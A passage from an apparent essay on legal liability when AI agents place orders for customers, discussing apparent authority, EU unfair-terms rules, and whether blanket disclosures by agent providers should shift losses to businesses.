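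The American rules on representatives might support them. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief that the representative has authority, which such a warning undermines, and a human representative who disclaims authority isn't liable for lacking it. The firm could therefore be worse off legally with the disclosure than without it. EU rules on unfair contract terms protect consumers against many blanket exclusions of liability, but they don't protect businesses like the heating firm.

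Companies already use notices this way with their own customers. Kaba alleges that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaim responsibility for keeping them secure.

A warning should shift some of the loss only if the firm could have acted on it. In the earlier example, an unapproved order was well worth a phone call. If the agent writes that the customer has not seen this order and gives a number where the firm can reach her, a firm that buys the boiler without calling has taken a risk it understood. But if a provider puts the same warning on every order, approved or not, the firm can't tell which customers to call. It would have to phone all of them, as it would with no disclosure, and would also have a weaker claim when something went wrong. Courts or lawmakers could prevent this by not letting a standard warning change who pays.
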